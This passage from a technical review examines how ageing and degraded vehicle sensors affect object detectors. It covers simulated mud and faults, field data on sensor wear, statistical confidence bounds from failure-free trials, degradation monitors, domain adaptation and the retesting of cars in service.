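The toolkit applies at most one fault to a frame. The synergistic routines combine causes, but only in preset pairs, such as a LiDAR scanning fault in fog. No pair in the catalogue combines a pitted windscreen with a misaligned camera, although an old car could easily have both.

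Possenti and colleagues demonstrated the software on Boreas, a public set of driving recordings from a 5-megapixel camera, a 128-beam LiDAR and a rotating radar. The radar gives a full picture of echo strength in 400 directions, whereas a production car radar often outputs only a list of targets, so the radar routines may not transfer directly. The published examples show one frame per sensor. For some, the researchers tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the largest effect, so these examples illustrate the effect clearly but are not typical.

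They say they have not calibrated the severity levels against measurements of degraded sensors, and they advise reading the results as "sensitivity evidence" rather than as safety figures. If one detector loses 5 percent of its score at the moderate level and another loses 30 percent, the second is more sensitive to that pattern, but the results don't show how many cars on the road have it. Possenti and colleagues also warn that diagnostic software trained on these faults needs testing on real degraded data.

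### Mud in six simulated scenes

*Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (Csikor and Hollósi, 2026) uses the commercial driving simulator aiSim to compare object detectors behind increasing amounts of mud. The researchers rendered 7,288 clean images of six scenes: a car park, a roundabout, a city-centre street, a snowy main road, and a residential street in dry weather and in rain. They rendered each scene again at ten levels of contamination, which gave about 72,880 muddy images.

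The researchers tested six families of detectors (YOLOv8, YOLO-World, YOLO-NAS, YOLOv11, YOLOv12 and RT-DETR), most of them in several sizes. All were trained on the COCO photographs, with no further training on muddy or simulated images. They combined four scores, including mAP, into a robustness index, which is 1 minus the average relative loss. If two scores fall by 10 percent and the other two by 20 percent, the index is 0.85.

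Mud reduced detection in every network family. The smallest networks lost the most, even though they had been competitive on clean images. Medium-sized networks did almost as well as the largest, and YOLOv11 was the most robust family at nearly every level of contamination. A developer who chose a small network based on clean test images could therefore see a large drop in detection in muddy winter conditions. However, the index measures relative loss, so a detector that performs poorly on clean images can still score well if mud makes it only slightly worse.

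More mud did not always do more harm. Robustness dipped markedly in several families when about 12 percent of the picture was dirty, but improved at around 14 percent. Csikor and Hollósi attribute the dip to the mud's position, because the random patterns at 12 percent happened to lie closer to the centre. This is plausible, since distant vehicles usually appear there, but the evidence is only that the dip coincided with more central mud. Moving the same patch of mud from the edge to the centre would test the explanation directly.

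Another weakness is that the measure of dirtiness can miss mud. The researchers did not know how aiSim generates its mud, so they compared each muddy image with its clean version and counted the pixels whose brightness differed by more than a threshold. Grey mud in front of grey asphalt hardly changes the brightness, so it can count as clean even though it may hide a lane marking. A thin film that changes every pixel by slightly less than the threshold gives a dirtiness of zero.

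Csikor and Hollósi present their results as comparisons between detectors under identical conditions, not as predictions for real roads. They suggest next recording real dirty images and calibrating the simulated dirt against them.

### What makes a simulation valid?

Engineers can check simulated degradation by comparing physical measurements. If a real pitted windscreen transmits 88 percent of the light, scatters 1.5 percent and lowers the camera's MTF50 by a tenth, the simulated one should do the same. *VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator for robot sensors, shows how close such a match can be. For a camera that counts single photons, the simulated detection statistic was 0.221 and the measured one 0.229. For a camera that records only changes in brightness, the simulated counts differed from a real recording by 1.5 percent for increases and 5.8 percent for decreases. Engineers could make the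 same comparison for an eight-year-old camera, but they would need a real one to measure.

*SCORE* (2026), which concerns aircraft flying in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, adjusts its simulated degradation until it statistically matches real bad-weather recordings. It calculates the true distances from the geometry of the simulated scene, so the degradation can't corrupt the answers used for scoring. Such adjustment could give severity levels a physical meaning. Testing the match requires a second set of recordings, because a model with enough adjustable parameters will match almost any data it was tuned to.

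Simulated degradation has to match more than the sharpness of real degraded images. *SS-SFR* (2024) blurred simulated road images until their sharpness, measured as MTF50, fell from 0.245 to about 0.119 cycles per pixel. Three detectors trained on the blurred images lost only 0.6 to 1.9 percent of their performance. But a water droplet with the same average effect on MTF50 can completely hide a small figure.

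A stronger test compares the detector's errors on paired recordings. A team could mount two identical cameras side by side, one behind new glass and one behind worn glass, and then apply the simulated wear to images from the camera behind new glass. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians through the new glass, 72 of those 90 with real wear, and 72 with simulated wear. Each kind of wear makes it miss 18 of the 90, but if only four people are missed in both cases, the overlap is about what chance would produce (18 × 18/90 = 3.6). The real wear might hide people in front of a low sun while the simulated wear hides people far away, in which case training on the simulated images would address the wrong errors.

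The most demanding test is to predict the performance of a real aged sensor that was not used to tune the simulation. The engineers would measure the sensor's condition, publish the predicted detection range and then drive the car to check the prediction.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, come fairly close to simulating such degradation. They injected sensor faults into Apollo, Baidu's automated-driving software, and ran 100 simulated scenarios per fault. A search program varied the faults to find safety violations that did not occur with healthy sensors. Rotating the LiDAR caused violations in 95 scenarios on average and rotating the camera in fewer than one, presumably because Apollo relies mainly on the LiDAR for distance. These counts are not accident rates, because the program searched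 specifically for faults that cause violations.

They then took ten violations for each of five faults, repeated the selection five times, and recreated the cases with a real vehicle:

| Simulated fault | Physical stand-in | Violations reproduced, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera lens | Sheets of paper | 60% |
| Scattered particles on the lens | Coloured confetti | 62% |
| LiDAR turned | LiDAR turned by hand | 82% |
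| LiDAR displaced | LiDAR mounted elsewhere | 80% |
| Strong light on camera and LiDAR | Powerful torch | 92% |

The simulation was most reliable for faults that the team could recreate exactly or almost exactly, and less reliable for dirt. The team repeated only cases in which the simulated car had failed, so the experiment measures false alarms but not missed dangers, where the simulated car succeeds and the real one fails. Missed dangers matter more for approval. The team also chose the paper and confetti to match the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simulated faults resemble those on old cars.

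### How old is a sensor at severity 3?

None of the severity scales described here is tied to years or kilometres of use. An opacity of 0.3, an "extreme" laser fault and ten passes of a sandblaster are repeatable, but nobody can say whether they correspond to the average car after five years or the worst one after twenty. A manufacturer could choose mild settings and report that its detector withstands ageing, and an authority would have no basis for objecting.

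Field data would provide the missing link. Suppose measurements showed that windscreen haze grows by 0.1 percentage points per 10,000 kilometres on average, and twice as fast in deserts. (These figures are invented.) If severity 3 meant 1.5 percent haze, it would then correspond to 150,000 kilometres for an average car and 75,000 for a desert one. What a developer needs, in the notation used earlier, is the distribution

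p(θ | age, distance, climate)

where θ is the condition of the sensor and its cover.

The first step would be to sample cars in service. Scrapyards have too many crashed cars and workshops have too many with known faults, but selecting at random from cars due for periodic inspection would avoid much of this bias. A single survey would mix up ageing with changes in design, since ten-year-old cars have older sensor designs than two-year-old ones. Measuring the same cars again every year or two would separate the two effects, but slowly. Taxis and delivery vans would reach high mileages sooner, though without long exposure to sun and frost.

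The team would then measure each sensor's θ: the transmission and haze of the cover, the sharpness (MTF) across the image, the noise, the laser power and the aim. It should take all these measurements on the same car, because the problems may be related. Suppose 10 percent of ten-year-old cars have a heavily pitted windscreen and 10 percent have a camera misaligned by more than half a degree. If the two problems are unrelated, 1 percent of cars have both. Rough gravel roads could cause both and raise that share to 3 or 4 percent. Replacing windscreens lowers it, because a new windscreen has no pits but the camera may be left misaligned. Simulating each problem independently would miss both effects.

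Rare combinations require a large sample. The team would need about 300 cars to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one with a combination that occurs in 1 percent of the fleet. Estimating how common the combination is would take many more.

Given the distribution, the software draws an age and climate for each scene, then a matching θ, and renders the scene with it. The software can include rare combinations ten times as often as they occur and count each result one-tenth as much, which gives a better estimate of their effect without distorting the average. A few aged sensors should be kept out of the whole process for the final test.

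Some of these steps have public examples, but the chain is incomplete:

| Step | What researchers have done publicly |
|---|---|
| Collect sensors and covers from service | Stowe and colleagues searched repair shops and junkyards but found too little variety; the Audi team collected 12 dirty covers, each after about two days of driving |
| Measure their condition | Laboratories have methods for transmission, sharpness, noise, laser power and aim |
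| Fit the distribution by age, distance and climate | Some results against laboratory test cycles, such as Pandey's for six cameras; apparently none against all three in service |
| Render datasets | Several public tools, including the one by Possenti and colleagues |
| Predict the performance of an aged sensor | Tian and colleagues tested predictions on a real vehicle, but with stand-ins for the damage |

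Even a complete field study would describe only earlier models. A new car may have the same kind of windscreen and a similar camera position, so data on pitting should carry over reasonably well. Data on laser ageing may not carry over if the new LiDAR uses a different laser. The manufacturer would have to start with sensor covers from older cars and chamber tests of the new parts, then correct the simulated distribution of degradation as its own cars age.

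## How far do tests on new sensors count as evidence for old ones?

Until someone measures how sensors age in service, a manufacturer may hope that an excellent result with new sensors leaves enough margin for wear. Take an emergency-braking system that completes 30,000 independent trials with clean, calibrated sensors and never fails. If its true failure rate per trial is q, the chance of a perfect run of N trials is (1 − q)ᴺ. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, set that chance equal to α, the risk of a wrong claim that the assessor will accept:

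(1 − q)ᴺ = α, which gives q ≈ ln(1/α)/N

If a system passes all N = 30,000 trials, the manufacturer can claim with 95 percent confidence (α = 0.05) that its failure rate q is at most 1 in 10,000. A system that failed more often would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial.

A claim based on trials holds only for the mix of roads, weather and sensor conditions in those trials. Bishop and Povyakalo, writing about nuclear protection systems, note that the safety standard IEC 61508 explicitly assumes that test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation. Trials on new sensors don't meet that assumption for a fleet of ten-year-old cars.

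### How far can the inputs move?

Learning theorists have a general way to carry a result from one distribution to another. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of inputs. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the correct answer for each input stays the same, then

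R(θₜ) ≤ R(θ₀) + TV(P₀, Pₜ)

where P₀ and Pₜ are the distributions of inputs from new and aged sensors. The error can rise only through inputs that have become more common, and at worst the network gets all of those wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a version with an extra term for changed labels.

The bound is useful when few inputs change. If 2 percent of images now contain a splash and the rest are unchanged, an error rate of 1 percent can rise to at most 3 percent. But ageing usually changes every image a little. Suppose one pixel dies and is always black, while in a new camera it is exactly black in 1 percent of images. The distance is then at least 0.99, so the bound allows the network to be wrong nearly every time, although one dead pixel would hardly affect the network.

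If a network can separate clean scans from muddy ones with a 1 percent error rate on each, the distance between the two kinds of scan is at least 0.98. The degradation that software recognises most reliably therefore gives the weakest guarantee that test results carry over. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) traces this pessimism to the assumption that errors could fall on any set of inputs, which is not true of a particular kind of classifier.

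Ben-David and colleagues replaced total variation with a distance that counts only differences in how often two classifiers of the chosen kind disagree. Developers can estimate this distance from unlabelled images, but the new bound also includes the combined error of the best single classifier on both kinds of image, which nobody can measure without labelled images from aged sensors. The bound adds an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the network's complexity (VC dimension). For a VC dimension of one million, the allowance stays above 0.1 until the developer has many billions of images.

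### Reweighting cannot create missing data

Developers can sometimes correct a test set for a different mix of conditions. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of cars by day and 10 percent at night, and 10 percent of the test images were taken at night. The average miss rate is 2.8 percent. If older cars do 30 percent of their driving at night, weighting each night image by 3 and each day image by 0.78 gives the correct average miss rate for them, 4.4 percent.

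The weight for each input is its probability in the new mix divided by its probability in the old one, so reweighting works only if every input that can occur in the new mix could also have occurred in the old one. If no test image was taken through a pitted windscreen, there are no images to reweight for that condition. Having only a few is not much better. If 3 of 30,000 test images were taken through pitted windscreens, but such windscreens account for 5 percent of operation, each of the three gets a weight of 500, and the result for all vehicles with pitted windscreens depends on three images.

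### The price of 5 percent

Now suppose the braking system spends 5 percent of its operation in a degraded state that no trial covered. The trials place no limit on its failure rate there, so the overall bound is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0501

or about 5 percent, 500 times the original figure. Another million trials with clean sensors would leave it at 5 percent, while a few hundred in the degraded state would reduce it sharply:

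| Failure-free trials in the degraded state | Bound for that state | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 501 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 16 in 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1,430 | 0.21% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

Reaching 2 in 10,000 requires a bound of (0.0002 − 0.000095)/0.05, or 0.21 percent, for the degraded state, which takes about 1,430 trials. Each of the two bounds has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so they hold jointly with at least 90 percent confidence.

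Bishop and Povyakalo's method does better by treating all the trials as one result. If the system had been bad enough to produce more than three failures on average over all the trials, the chance of seeing none would have been below 5 percent. The worst case still consistent with the result therefore has three expected failures to divide between the two states. It does most harm to put them all in the state with the fewest trials for its share of operation, which gives an overall bound of

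q = max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

where pᵢ is the share of operation in state i and nᵢ the number of trials there. With this formula, 750 degraded trials are enough for 2 in 10,000 at the full 95 percent confidence, and 1,500 restore the original 1 in 10,000.

### What counts as a trial?

A camera running at 30 frames per second records 1,430 frames in about 48 seconds, but neighbouring frames are no more independent than repeated LiDAR scans of the same lump of mud. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* similarly describes successive decisions by a vehicle's safety monitor as approximately independent at best.

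Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) suggest in *Bootstrapping confidence* that a whole trip could count as one trial. That avoids treating neighbouring frames as independent, but it doesn't account for trips that share a sensor. If a team makes 143 trips with each of ten pitted windscreens, and failure depends mainly on the pattern of pits, it has closer to ten trials than 1,430. The sample therefore needs many worn sensors as well as many roads.

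An assessor who doubts that the trials are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022) do this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* to derive conservative bounds for failure-free tests.

### Testing by sensor condition

The calculation requires three things that manufacturers seldom publish: an estimate of how much driving is done with sensors in each condition, tests in each condition, and limits beyond which the car turns the function off. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can run every scenario on its list and still not know the remaining risk, because the list doesn't include how often each scenario occurs. A test of a pitted windscreen at sunset reveals a weakness, but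 how much that weakness adds to the risk depends on how many old cars drive into low sun.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show what an average can hide. They trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, and counted how many people it found in different weather and light:

| Condition | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
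| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The figure for all conditions is precise and describes clear days well, but the detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 people may have appeared in far fewer than 22 images. Herd and colleagues did not divide the data by the state of the camera, though their method would allow it.

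The estimates are Bayesian, so they combine the data with a starting assumption. With thousands of observations, the assumption hardly matters. For the 22 people in fog, changing the assumed success rate from 10 to 90 percent moves the estimate from 22 to 28 percent. For a condition with no data, the estimate is just the assumption, reported with total uncertainty. An assessor who reads only the estimate could mistake an untested windscreen for a mediocre one, whereas the classical bound of 100 percent is hard to misread.

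Wrongly recorded conditions distort results most where data are scarce. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into the foggy category and found that the foggy estimate improved visibly. Moving 20 of the 4,242 clear-day people, including 13 who were detected, would raise the foggy detection rate from 25 to about 43 percent. Similarly, a workshop that records a few clean windscreens as pitted would make pitted ones look safer.

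Dividing operation into many sensor conditions need not require more trials. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 30,000 failure-free trials give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of failure, however many conditions there are, if each condition's share of the trials matches its share of operation. A manufacturer that doesn't know these shares needs more trials. If it has 20 conditions and knows only that none exceeds 10 percent of operation, it needs 3,000 trials in each, or 60,000 in all.

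Errors in the estimated shares directly affect the overall bound. With 1,430 degraded trials, the bound is 2 in 10,000 if the degraded share is 5 percent, 3 in 10,000 if it is 10 percent, and 5 in 10,000 if it is 20 percent. The bound is most sensitive to errors in the shares of rare conditions. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 trials cover five classes of demand, and the rarest gets only six trials because it is expected to make up 0.2 percent of operation. If its true share is 10 percentage points higher, the bound rises from 0.1 to 4 percent. Adding 300 trials in that class lowers the bound to 0.22 percent. Extra trials would also suit a sensor condition whose frequency is mostly a guess.

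Each condition also has to be narrow enough for one failure rate to describe it. If a condition covers windscreen haze from 0 to 2 percent but every test uses 0.5 percent, the tests are weak evidence for a windscreen near 2 percent. Testing only at the upper end would not reliably cover the rest of the range either, because Stowe and colleagues found that heavier damage sometimes did less harm.

### How much does a monitor help?

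If the car withdraws the function whenever it detects degradation, only operation with undetected degradation counts in full. A monitor that catches 90 percent of degraded operation reduces the untested share from 5 to 0.5 percent, and the overall bound from 501 to 51 in 10,000. At 99 percent, the bound would be 6 in 10,000. Degraded operation before the monitor responds also counts as undetected, including the roughly 15 minutes that one of Stowe and colleagues' cars took to report a blocked radar.

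But the 99 percent figure also needs evidence. If there are still no braking tests in the degraded state, the assessor has to treat every missed case as a failure. Reaching 2 in 10,000 then requires showing that the monitor misses no more than 0.21 percent of cases, which takes 1,430 independent cases of degradation without a miss. That is the same number as before, although testing a monitor on a dirty camera is cheaper than driving at a target.

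Testing the monitor and the braking system together makes better use of the trials, because a trial fails only if both do. If braking fails in 1 percent of degraded trials, the braking system alone has practically no chance of completing 1,430 of them without a failure. With a monitor that catches 95 percent of those failures, the chance rises to about 49 percent. However, the monitor has to catch the cases in which the detector is wrong, and catching a large share of degraded images does not ensure that. The monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on frosted runway images rejected only 16 percent of the images with detection errors.

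### Can a network keep up with its sensor?

A developer could let the network adapt as the sensor ages, instead of testing an unchanged network on old sensors. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) names ageing sensors as one use for this. In its method, gradual self-training, the current network labels a batch of slightly newer data, and the developer trains the next network on those labels. The developer repeats this with each new batch and needs human labels only at the start.

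One test of gradual adaptation used American school portraits, with the task of classifying each pupil's gender. A network trained on portraits from 1905 to 1935 was 98 percent accurate on other portraits from those years but 75 percent accurate on portraits from around 1970. Adapting the network directly to the later portraits raised its accuracy on them to 77 percent. Adapting it through the years in between instead raised it to 84 percent.

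The theory requires each step to be small compared with the margin by which the network separates the classes. Even then, the bound on the loss at least doubles with every step. Starting from 1 percent, it passes 100 percent after six updates, and Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the error really does grow exponentially. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, found a much better bound under somewhat weaker assumptions. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, it is

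ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n

where ε₀ is the initial error, T the number of steps, Δ the average distance between one step and the next, and n the number of unlabelled examples per step. The error now grows in proportion to the number of steps. But TΔ is the total distance that the inputs have moved, so a heavily worn sensor has a weak bound however finely the developer divides its history.

Self-training also needs all the pictures to change a little at a time. Kumar and colleagues found that it did not help when they instead mixed in a growing share of pictures from the final period. Slow pitting of one windscreen resembles the kind of change that works, unlike a camera knocked out of line overnight or a fleet in which more cars each month have a badly repaired bumper.

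*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that learns a continuous path between the periods. It reached 87.6 percent on the portraits, against 82.6 for gradual self-training. The other tests used rotated digits, coloured digits and a table of forest data. Classifying a centred digit is very different from finding a pedestrian in traffic. If a worn camera makes a detector miss distant pedestrians, self-training labels the places where they stand as empty road, and the next network learns to miss those pedestrians too.

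Networks that adapt continuously while in use have a similar weakness. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists their main problems as forgetting the original training and accumulating errors. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) describe the end state as collapse, in which a network assigns every input to a few classes. They restore some layers to their original state when the predictions become too concentrated. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods over 256 batches of images with changing corruptions, but that is a short run compared with ten years of driving.

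Adaptation also weakens the original evidence. The 30,000 trials tested one fixed network, and every update produces a different network that has not been through those trials. A manufacturer would have to repeat at least some of the trials after each update, or limit what an update can change.

### Training for the expected drift

A developer can try to make a network less sensitive to ageing from the start, then keep it fixed. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) tested this on real ageing sensors, though not on vehicles. The data came in ten batches, collected from 16 gas sensors over three years. Landers trained a classifier on the first two batches, tuned it on the next three, then froze it and tested it on the last five.

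The method adds a penalty during training if the network's output changes strongly when its input moves in the direction of the expected drift. The reasoning comes from a bound on how much the average loss r varies over the time in service T:

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫ E‖J Ẋ‖² dt

Here Ẋ is the speed and direction in which the inputs move, J is the network's sensitivity to such movement, and β is a constant that links changes in output to changes in loss. Drift does little harm if the network is insensitive to movement in the direction of the drift.

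Average accuracy on the last five batches rose from 58 to 68 percent. With randomly chosen directions, accuracy was 57 percent, so the gain came from knowing how the sensors drift. In a simulation, an error of 20 degrees in the assumed direction increased the variation in loss by 39 percent, and a direction at right angles to the true one increased it about 30-fold.

For a car, the equivalent would be to learn how haze, blur and misalignment change the images and train against those changes. This needs early data from ageing sensors and does not cover kinds of wear that appear only later. The bound also limits only how much the loss varies, so the loss can be steady but high. Making the gas classifier insensitive in all directions gave by far the steadiest loss, but accuracy fell to 50 percent. Robust training can improve a car's chances in trials with old sensors, but those trials are still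 necessary.

### Retesting cars in service

Testing old sensors, where they exist, gives the most direct evidence. A manufacturer could draw 300 eight-year-old cars at random and put each through a standard braking test with its own windscreen, bumper and calibration. If all 300 pass, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of cars of that age would fail. The method needs no model of ageing and includes combinations of damage that nobody thought to simulate.

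The bound assumes that the sample is random. Owners who ignore a cracked windscreen may also ignore the invitation to take part, in which case the bound applies only to the cars of careful owners. A pass on a dry track is also weak evidence of how a car would perform in low sun. A sample of 300 cars is poor at detecting a trend, too. If 0.5 percent of cars would fail, the sample has a 78 percent chance of including at least one failure, and if 1.5 percent would fail, the chance is 99 percent. A single failure therefore doesn't show whether the failure rate has tripled.

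Records of ordinary driving are far more plentiful, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use past safe operation to build confidence step by step. Their basic model gives every trip the same probability of a mishap, but ageing changes that probability. A million safe trips in a fleet's first three years include none with a ten-year-old radar. The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that logs which count failures without separating missed hazards from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Logs that omit the sensor's condition have a similar gap.

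Retesting also always comes late for the oldest cars, because there are no older cars to test first. A manufacturer could deal with this by approving the function up to a certain age or mileage and extending the limit as retested cars pass. Owners would then have to accept that a function they paid for might switch off if retested cars failed.
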